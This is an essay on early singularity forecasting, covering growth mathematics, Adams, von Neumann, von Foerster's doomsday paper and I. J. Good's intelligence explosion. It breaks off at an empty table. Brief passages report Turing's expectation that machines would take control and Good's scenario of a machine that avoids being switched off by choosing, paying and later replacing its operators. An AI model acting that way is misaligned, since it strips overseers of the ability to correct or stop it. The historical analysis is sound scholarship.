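# The technological singularity as inevitable and unpredictable: the two claims in early futurist writing and the tension between them

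## The two claims and the mathematics behind the word "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology brings about an intelligence greater than human, after which existing models of human affairs fail. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings that writers have given the term, among them accelerating change, machines that improve themselves, and a horizon past which nobody can predict.

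Vinge's abstract predicts that superhuman intelligence will arrive and that the human era will then end. Later, the essay describes this ending as a limit on what we can know, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The arrival claim, that superhuman intelligence will come, needs different evidence from the unknowability claim, that nobody can foresee what comes after it. The two claims sound odd together because the forecaster professes to know what will happen in 2030 but can say nothing about the world of 2031. Predicting the end of the human era is also already a statement about the aftermath. How odd the combination is depends on how strongly the forecaster means each claim.

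### How strong the claims are

The weak form of the arrival claim is that superhuman intelligence will probably come at some time. The strong form is that it is bound to come, and by a stated date. The claim is ambiguous mainly because "inevitable" has three meanings. Read literally, it means certain, so that no choice or accident could prevent the event. It can also mean that something will happen unless it is stopped, as a dropped glass will reach the floor unless somebody catches it. Used loosely, it means little more than "very likely". Vinge's wording covers all three. He would "be surprised" by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030, which is a statement of probability. He also wrote that if the singularity "can happen, it will", a claim that depends on whether it is possible, and he called its coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology.

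A dated forecast is clearly wrong if the date passes and the event hasn't happened. A forecast of high probability is harder to fault, since someone who gave ninety percent odds may have been right about the odds even if the event doesn't happen. The claim that the singularity will happen unless something stops it is the hardest to test. Until the forecaster specifies what would count as a stop, such as a war, a ban, chips that no longer improve, or the difficulty of the problem, no delay counts against the claim. With a long enough list of exceptions, it is true whatever happens.

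"Unpredictable" has an equally wide range of meanings. In the weak form of the unknowability claim, the aftermath is uncertain in detail, like next April's weather in Oslo. A meteorologist cannot say which days will be wet but can say how often it rains there in April. In an intermediate form, the forecaster lacks the concepts needed to describe what will happen. A Roman engineer could not have estimated the odds of a dispute over software licenses, because he could not have stated what the dispute was about, though he might have guessed correctly that people would still go to court over property. In the strong form, even that guess is unavailable, because no statement about the later world, however general or hedged, is better supported than its denial.

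Here too, Vinge's statements span the whole range. He speaks of "best guesses" about the later world, thinks it too different for "the classical frame of good and evil", and reports that science-fiction writers found their extrapolations ending in "the unknowable". The strong form is hard to defend, because anyone who accepts that energy will still be conserved after the singularity, or that nothing will travel faster than light, has already given it up.

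### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" appeals partly because the mathematics behind it seems to support both claims, by giving a definite date and no prediction for what follows. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an expression has no value or stops behaving regularly, such as x = 0 for the expression 1/x. Some growth formulas, but not all, reach such a point at a finite date.

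Let x be the size of something that grows, x' its increase per year, and k a constant. Exponential growth obeys x' = kx, so the increase is proportional to the size, as with money at compound interest. Starting from a size x0, the solution is

x(t) = x0·e^(kt),

where e is about 2.718. The percentage rate never changes, and the value is finite at every date, however remote.

Hyperbolic growth obeys x' = kx². Now the percentage rate is itself proportional to size, so that a quantity that has doubled also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow 1/x instead of x. As x rises, 1/x falls, and under this law it falls by the same amount every year (its rate of change is −x'/x², which is just −k). Something that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite day. Hence 1/x = 1/x0 − kt, or

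x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t),

and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0). With x0 = 1 and k = 0.02 a year, the two laws run as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

At year 10 the two quantities differ by only about 2 percent, which a noisy record would hide. The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second time and 6.25 years the third. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to 50 years, and infinitely many doublings occur before year 50.

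That date is exact only for one law with one set of constants. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, work through a cruder case in which a population of two grows at 2 percent a year and the growth rate doubles each time the population does. The population becomes infinite after 69.3 years, about seven weeks after it reaches 1,024. If the rate had risen smoothly with the population instead of jumping at each doubling, the same start would have led to infinity in 50 years, about 19 years sooner.

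The starting value matters too. Johansen and Sornette (2001), who fitted a law of this family to population figures in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the initial condition determines the critical date. In the table's example, starting at 1.1 instead of 1 moves the date from year 50 to about year 45. The exponent matters even more. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) gives the time of the singularity for x' = k·x^n, with n above 1, as 1/((n − 1)·k·x0^(n−1)). With a starting value of 1 and the same k, an exponent of 2 gives 50 years, 1.5 gives 100, and 1.1 gives 500. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and never reaches a singularity.

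Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the law x' = x·log(x), under which a quantity that starts above 1 eventually overtakes every exponential but always stays finite. To test whether a curve has a singularity, one adds up the time that each further gain takes, all the way to infinity. The curve has a singularity only if that total is finite. Ord's practical example is a measure of machine intelligence that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That curve is finite at every date, although many people would call such growth hyperbolic.

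The hyperbolic formula does not describe growth after its end date. One day past year 50, it gives roughly −18,250, which makes no sense as a population or an amount of computing power. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* explains that the graph of a curve with the same shape has two separate pieces, which mathematicians treat as two different solutions. Only the piece containing the starting point solves the original problem, and the negative number lies on the other piece. Software can hide this gap, and *Blow up in finite time* (John D. Cook, 2024) warns that a numerical method used to compute a value past the blow-up will return a meaningless finite number.

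### Where a model stops

Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity follows such a curve to the end. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of "singularity" but says that few, if any, people find it plausible. He also complains that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Ord sets out the usual view, that the law may fit for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of sizes, until an effect once too small to notice takes over. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "always mathematical idealisations" and treat them as signs of an approaching change of regime. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) records that others conclude only that growth of this kind cannot last in a finite system.

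Even a dripping tap produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sornette and Cauwels describe the neck of water from which a drop hangs. As the neck thins, the stress on it grows and it thins faster, until it snaps at a definite moment, the finite-time singularity. The equation for the neck has no solution after that because the neck no longer exists, but Newton's laws still describe the drop's fall.

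Sometimes the infinity comes from the choice of scale. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. A system that fails one task in a hundred averages a hundred tasks per failure, and one that fails one in a thousand averages a thousand. If the second system became perfectly reliable, its average would become infinite, although its success rate would rise only from 99.9 percent to 100. Ord compares this to the equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 to describe a black hole, which had a singularity at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates and would vanish in better ones, while the singularity at the center would remain.

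In 1983 Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", a phrase quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is roughly a path through space and time that breaks off with no possible continuation. A traveler on such a path would reach its end after a finite time on her own watch. Infinite curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a path to break off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), although people often picture a singularity as a point where gravity becomes infinite. Many physicists attribute the broken paths to a failure of the theory rather than a feature of the world, as they already do with the infinities that Newtonian gravity yields for point particles. Others trust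 general relativity here and accept the broken paths as a surprising feature of the universe.

The event horizon, which is distinct from the singularity, is the boundary from inside which no light escapes, so it hides the interior of a black hole from everyone outside. A traveler who crosses it notices nothing unusual at that moment, and general relativity still describes what happens to her until she reaches the singularity. There, no one can use the theory to predict what happens, whereas the horizon only prevents people outside from observing what the theory describes. A prediction horizon, a date beyond which a given observer cannot forecast usefully, is closer to an event horizon than to a singularity. It is a weaker limit in one respect, because it recedes as the observer moves forward in time, like the horizon at sea.

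The event Vinge describes does not require a mathematical singularity. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises along a straight line, without accelerating, while human intelligence stays flat. The lines cross on a calculable date. Kendiukhov likewise separates a "weak" singularity, in which machines surpass humans, from a "strong" one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, and he grants that slow, steady growth could produce the weak kind.

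In his own model, growth is exponential while human engineers do the work and hyperbolic once machines replace them. If humans start out a hundred times ahead and machine performance doubles every eighteen months, machines catch up after about ten years and their performance becomes infinite about two years later. He offers these figures only as an illustration. He also says that the transition would make further forecasts impossible, but the equations support this only in the sense that they have no values past the date when performance becomes infinite. Another model might apply after that date, as Newton's laws do for the falling drop. Whether one could depends on what a human forecaster can know about a mind more capable than her own, and a growth curve is no evidence about that either way.

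## Laws of acceleration and their end dates, 1904 to 1960

Decades before anyone based a forecast on intelligent machines, the American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate where accelerating change was heading. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he used coal to measure the progress of a whole society. He reckoned that the world's coal output, measured in useful power, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Six doublings multiply power by 64, but tonnage needed to grow only 16 to 21 times, because each ton gave three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this accurate enough, though he gave no figure for an actual steamer of 1835.

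The law of 1904 describes exponential growth, so it has no end date. Ten doublings in a century multiply a quantity by 1,024, and Adams wrote that the forces at society's disposal had grown a thousand times or more since 1800. He thought that at that rate an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in ways no earlier mind could imagine.

Henry Adams had weaker grounds for expecting the growth to continue than his tone suggested. He wrote that a law of acceleration was as constant as any law of mechanics and would not relax to suit human convenience. John Stuart Mill and two generations after him had wrongly expected growth to level off, and radium had recently shown that matter held far more energy than anyone had supposed. But Adams had figures for only one century. For the eighteenth, he conceded that "theory may assume what it likes", and suggested a doubling time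 of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five.

When Adams did predict an end to acceleration, he located it in the human mind. If science went on doubling its complexity every ten years, people would soon be unable to follow it, and he thought the average mind had already fallen behind by 1850. He suggested several possible outcomes without choosing among them. The mind might burn up like a meteor, stop growing as a plant does, settle down after an explosion, or swing round into a new equilibrium like a comet passing the sun. He said only that another generation of such growth would require a new kind of social mind, and that the mind "would need to jump".

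### A series of square roots

Adams gave dates five years later in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he finished on January 1, 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in Adams (1919), *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The word "phase" comes from chemistry, where it means a state such as ice, water or steam, and a substance passes abruptly from one to another at a critical point. Adams proposed that human thought had phases too. A Religious Phase lasted from prehistory to about 1600, and a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo, Descartes and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase had just begun. After it would come an Ethereal Phase, named for the ether that physicists then supposed to carry light, in which people would think in pure mathematics and metaphysics.

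Under Adams's rule, each phase moves at the square of the average speed of the one before. He took this to mean that a phase lasts as many years as the square root of its predecessor's length. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years. The square root of 300 is 17.3, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of seventeen and a half is about 4.2, so the Ethereal Phase would end in 1921 and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities".

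Adams then asked what would change if the Mechanical Phase lasted a hundred years longer. A Mechanical Phase of 400 years would give an Electric Phase of 20 years and an Ethereal Phase of about four and a half, ending in mid-2024, which Adams gave as "about 2025". His arithmetic is right both times. He added that a physicist might say the Mechanical Phase had ended by about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he did not work out the dates for that case.

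| End of Mechanical Phase | Length of Electric Phase (years) | Length of Ethereal Phase (years) | End of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 2024 |

On the first line, thought had reached its limit eighteen years before Adams wrote the essay. The formula adds twenty to twenty-five years to whatever year the historian picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase, so the date of the limit depends almost entirely on that choice.

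Worse, the result depends on the unit of time, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. The square root of 300 years is a different length of time from the square root of 3,600 months. Counted in months, the Electric Phase lasts 60 months, or five years, and the Ethereal Phase less than eight months, so the series ends in 1905, whereas counting in centuries moves the end to around 2205. A real law of growth does not depend on the unit. The hyperbolic curve, for example, reaches infinity on the same day whether one measures time in years or in minutes.

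The series also does not stop by itself. After the 4.2-year phase, the next square roots are 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. They approach 1 but stay above it, so every later phase would last more than a year and the total would be infinite. Hyperbolic doubling times, by contrast, have a finite total. Adams got an end date only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase, believing that pure mathematics was as far as thought could go.

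Applying the rule backward gives 300 squared, or 90,000 years, for the Religious Phase, a figure Adams admitted "might not exactly suit a physicist's views". Squaring again gives 8.1 billion years, nearly twice the age of the Earth, for the preceding phase of animal instinct.

It is hard to say how much of this Adams believed. In 1904 he proposed squares as a law of mind, but added that "any other formula would do as well". In the later essay he first tried the law by which a comet falls toward the sun, then gave it up because society had accelerated much faster than any comet. He wrote that the physicist should try another arrangement if his own did not fit the facts. His brother, Brooks Adams, recalled that he liked to startle guests with a paradox but was intensely serious about this philosophy.

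Adams gave two possibilities for what would come after 1921. Thought might subside into a long stationary period of the kind Mill had predicted. Or people might go on to control nature on a cosmic scale, and the results might be as surprising as water turning to steam or a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

Adams explained well why anyone in his position would find the next phase hard to describe. He imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago wondering what its kind might become. It would have wished to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, since those were improvements in directions it knew, but it could not have wished to become a mathematician. Even if some gift had let it foresee the human phase, it might have found there only "a few meagre pages, telling of impoverished life". This is the unknowability claim in its intermediate form. The ape has no concept of what it would need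 to predict, and it would mistake the greatest change in its line's history for a decline. Adams ignored his own point when he named the next two phases and said what people would think about in them.

Nothing that happened in 1921 could refute Henry Adams's prediction that thought would reach its limit that year, because thought has no unit of measurement and he never said what an observer would see when it reached that limit.

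### Progress without a cure

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), a pioneer of the electronic computer, described a crisis caused by the limited size of the Earth. He did not fit a curve to history. Since the industrial revolution, he argued, machines had let people do things faster. But human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so people had mostly used the extra speed to do things on a larger scale instead of in less time. Armies, markets and states spread over more territory, and this expansion absorbed the strains that new technology caused. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to stand alone in a war. With nuclear weapons and modern aircraft, he thought, perhaps no country was big enough, and the Earth had no room left for further expansion.

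Von Neumann expected the crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. As to when or how it would end, or what state of affairs would replace it, "nobody can say". The passage makes both claims, inevitability and unpredictability, and attaches a date to the first. The date came from *Fortune* rather than from his argument, because the magazine had commissioned the essay for a series on what America would be like twenty-five years later, in 1980. The politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren also wrote for the series, as The Free Press recounts.

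Von Neumann argued much more carefully that nobody could avoid the crisis by stopping the dangerous technologies. He said the branches of science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, blocking the harmful parts would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Governments had tried to separate them with military secrets, which lasted perhaps five years. Any country that broke a ban would gain a military advantage, so the ban would have to hold everywhere. A world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the underlying international conflicts had already been settled. Most important, in his view, prohibition went against the whole outlook of the industrial age. He could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

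Von Neumann's argument fits one of the three meanings of "inevitable", that something will happen unless somebody stops it, and gives reasons to think that nobody will. It is a better argument than Adams's analogy with mechanics because von Neumann says what stopping would require. It also supports a narrower conclusion. He thought technological progress in general was unstoppable, which does not make any particular invention certain, let alone give it a date.

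"For progress there is no cure", John von Neumann wrote, and any attempt to find automatically safe channels for it would fail. People could rely only on good judgment from day to day. In the closing passage, which appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he explained why he would not be more specific. Even smaller technological changes had transformed politics and society in ways nobody could have predicted, and most first guesses had been wrong. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and specified only the qualities people would need, "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He treated the future as uncertain in a familiar way and did not suggest, as Henry Adams had, that it might be unthinkable.

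Von Neumann was much more willing to make predictions about the technology itself. He thought that within a few decades energy might be as free as air and people would probably be altering the climate on purpose. *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (Fabius Maximus, 2018), which annotates the essay, credits his account of automation but marks both of these forecasts as misses. His warning about first guesses, which he had offered only for the political and social effects of inventions, therefore also applied to his forecasts of the inventions themselves.

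John von Neumann, who died in February 1957, is the first person on record to connect the word "singularity" with technological change. The evidence is a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a tribute by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their present form.

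The sentence is weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. In it Ulam summarizes von Neumann, though he quotes him directly in the sentence before. Ulam doesn't say which of them brought up the singularity. He describes only the appearance of approaching one, gives no date, and doesn't mention thinking machines. In a letter about the first draft, Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline but would have time to make changes.

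The surrounding paragraph also suggests a milder reading than the usual one. Ulam is discussing von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science, and quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The end of human affairs as we know them could therefore mean a change in what people care about. Vinge later took the remark to be about ordinary progress, not superhuman intelligence.

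"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term that both Ulam and von Neumann knew. The function 1/x has a simpler kind of singularity at zero, called a pole, while e^(1/x) has an essential singularity there. If x may be a complex number, e^(1/x) takes values as close as one likes to every possible number, however near x is to zero, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. As an image of the future, this would fit the claim that the future is unknowable better than any growth curve does, but Ulam gives no sign that he meant the term so exactly.

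Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War, and about the course of the war, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but none came. Ulam suspected that he relied too much on a purely rational view of how events come about, perhaps because of his work in game theory.

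### Infinite population on a Friday

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Unlike Adams and von Neumann, they tied their prediction to something countable, the human population, which they said would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

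They began with exponential growth, N' = aN, where N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists normally let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The population then levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans are different because they communicate. People form coalitions, and in the end humanity plays against nature almost as a single player. More people would then make a stronger coalition, so that a should rise with N. They wrote this as a = a0·N^(1/k), with a0 and k constants to be found from the data. The solution is

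N = K/(t0 − t)^k,

where t0 is the date on which the population becomes infinite. With k equal to 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic law.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed merely to copy one another. Least squares, a standard method for fitting a curve to data, gave t0 = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.99. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent, which is a very good fit for figures that span some hundred generations and include many educated guesses.

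"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave a further reason for trusting its date. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A reader in 1960 had to extend the record by only 4 percent and could get within about ten years. But over that short extension in time, the curve had to rise from three billion people to infinitely many.

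Much of the press took the date literally. Science News put it in a headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest man to warn of extinction, with "earnest and scholarly equations" to support him.

The exact day was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted value does fall within a day or so of the birthday, but Cohen also noted that von Foerster's paper gives an error of five and a half years either way, a range of May 2021 to May 2032.

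The table sets the formula beside the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For thirty years the real population was slightly above the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, writes that the formula held until the 1990s.

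After that, the actual population quickly fell behind the formula, in which each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. Shendruk calculated that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula's growth rate for late 2024 was 50 percent a year, which would require every woman and girl alive to give birth that year and nobody to die. On November 13, 2026, there were a little over 8 billion people, the formula's figure for 2003.

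The forecast is wrong even allowing for its error range, which extends more than five years from now. With the date moved to May 2032 and the rest unchanged, the formula still gives a population of about 33 billion today.

The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, is sure that von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect any of this to happen. He was replying to "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", Javier Birchenall's 2026 article in *Science*. Rocha says Birchenall gave von Foerster's paper due credit for its modeling and early successes and recorded its failure, but missed its humor. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) takes the paper's larger lesson to be that past data cannot predict a system able to adapt and regulate itself.

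The 1960 paper supports him in part. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a regulator that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. The paper treats the choice of level as less important than finding a way to keep to it. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the regulator would have to cut births by about half, to a little more than two children per family. The paper mentions proposals for laws and heavy taxes on larger families, and presents the task as extraordinarily difficult. Anyone who proposes such a regulator does not think the date is fixed. But the warning behind the joke was serious. The paper argues "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so famine would not halt the growth. People would have to halt it themselves, or their descendants would be "squeezed to death".

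Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", which is what they did. This is true of the formula, in which growth can only speed up, but it is a little harsh on the paper, which called for smaller families. Von Foerster and his co-authors failed to foresee that parents in most countries would have fewer children without a regulator to make them, though China's one-child policy came close to the kind of control they had in mind. In many countries, people now worry that too few children are being born.

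A law that fits past data well can still fail later. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives its end date a margin of five and a half years, but that margin assumes the law will continue to hold. It makes no allowance for the law failing, which was the risk that mattered. The paper's idea about coalitions was a guess at why growth had sped up, and the 24 estimates could not test whether that cause would last. The paper does acknowledge that the law fails when extended into the past, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It explains that communication could not have worked in the same way so far back, but it applies no such correction to the future.

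The population totals also gave little warning. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then began to fall, while the formula required it to keep rising. By 1993 the actual rate was about 1.5 percent, half the 3 percent the formula required. The total still matched the forecast because faster growth than predicted in the 1960s had put the population ahead. Anyone who checked only the total would have found the forecast confirmed for some twenty-five years after the growth rate began to fall.

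## Machines that design better machines, 1951 to 1985

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve that fitted past data, but they could only guess at what drove it. The mathematicians who first wrote about intelligent machines did propose a cause, since they expected progress to speed up once machines could improve machines. But no such machine had ever existed, so they had no past data to extrapolate from.

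*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes lectures from 1949 in which John von Neumann came close to the idea. He said that an automaton below a certain critical size can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that size, the process "can become explosive" because each automaton can build others more complex and more capable than itself. Von Neumann was explaining how complexity can grow at all, and he did not link the remark to thinking or to a date.

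Alan Turing (1951) considered thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program in Manchester. He thought it probable that such machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. He expected the machines to improve by learning, and did not argue that they would design their successors. Nor did he say what they would do with their control, beyond referring listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. In other remarks that year, quoted by the computer scientist Wilks (2019), Turing expected people to feel humbled even if they kept the machines obedient.

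### Good's four steps

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, described an "explosion" driven by machine design. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one, and that the explosion would clearly occur at that point. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed before. That speed is finite, so his explosion does not need the infinite value that a hyperbolic curve reaches. In support he cited a page of a statistics journal from 1951, the year of Turing's talk.

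The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
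4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat calls this a simple and elegant proof in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, but only part of it is. The opening definition cannot be false, but it doesn't show that such a machine will ever exist. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that the definition also assumes one can compare the intelligence of different systems.

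Counting design as an intellectual activity is also close to a matter of definition. But a working engineer spends much of her time waiting for prototypes, test results and deliveries. A machine that surpassed her at all the thinking would face the same delays unless it could also find a way to need fewer tests. How much faster it would finish a design is therefore an empirical question.

Chalmers spells out the inference from the first ultraintelligent machine to better ones. Suppose people build such a machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than the best they could build, and therefore better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies again. But each step assumes that a better machine is possible, which would be false if machines had reached an upper limit. Good had considered such a limit in 1962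 and thought it unlikely. If there were one, he wrote, the main hope for an explosion in science would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past the limit for machines.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is wholly empirical. A machine that could design a better one might not do so. In 1962 he had noted that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. An explosion also depends on the size of the gains, since successive improvements of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on would compound to less than 22 percent.

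In the 1959 lecture, Good supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, and that people would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. But he favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, partly because it would slow the transition and give people time to adapt.

Chalmers restates the argument in a form that could turn out to be false. He starts from a machine as intelligent as an average person, moves to one more intelligent than any person, and ends with one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that each stage will follow "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness to go on, and deliberate prevention. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.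 This restriction largely answers the complaint that "it will happen unless something stops it" excuses every delay. If machines of human intelligence existed, and willing, well-equipped designers could not improve on them, Chalmers's argument would be wrong. He admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to classify.

### From "unquestionably" to "more probable than not"

The four steps describe what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Good was much less sure that anyone would build one. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, quotes him as calling it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century. The word "unquestionably" therefore applies only to what would follow if the machine were built. The explosion could be no more probable than the machine that was to start it, so he was giving somewhat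 better than even odds that it would happen by the century's end.

He had offered other dates before. In the 1959 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, "for what it is worth". He based these dates on his estimates that the human cortex contained roughly ten billion neurons and that electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron, rather than on a trend.

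Good also needed a reason to think that people would build machines that surpass human intelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In 1962 he had similarly argued that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, they could build a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The comparison with Newton has some force, because his brain was built on much the same plan as anyone else's. It gives less support to the claim about ultraintelligence, since nobody has seen a brain that far surpasses Newton's or knows what one would cost.

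### The docile machine

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but Barrat includes it. An intelligence explosion could follow from a docile machine or a hostile one. The condition matters only for whether people could safely leave the inventing to machines. It is also hard to rely on, because people would be asking the machine how to control it before they knew whether to trust its answer.

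Five years later, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why people could not simply switch off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to attend to the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

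In 1965 Good thought the machine was worth the danger, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* records that he received the Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. He supplied a biography for the occasion, which nobody read out at the ceremony, and his longtime assistant later gave Barrat a copy. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that nobody could prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. The evidence is one private document, but Barrat quotes the passage directly.

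Good had given up his hope of a good outcome, and he now had a stronger reason to expect the machines. The four steps don't explain why people would build a machine they feared. A writer named Cade had supplied a reason in 1966, also listed in Muehlhauser's timeline. He argued that a nation led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the world, which guaranteed that somebody would sooner or later try to build one. Like von Neumann's case against banning dangerous technologies, this is an argument that nobody will stop, but it only guarantees an attempt, which may still fail.

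### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff (1985) expressed the feedback as equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He had spent his career working on mechanizing inductive inference, the drawing of general conclusions from data. The paper first sets out a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Description | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
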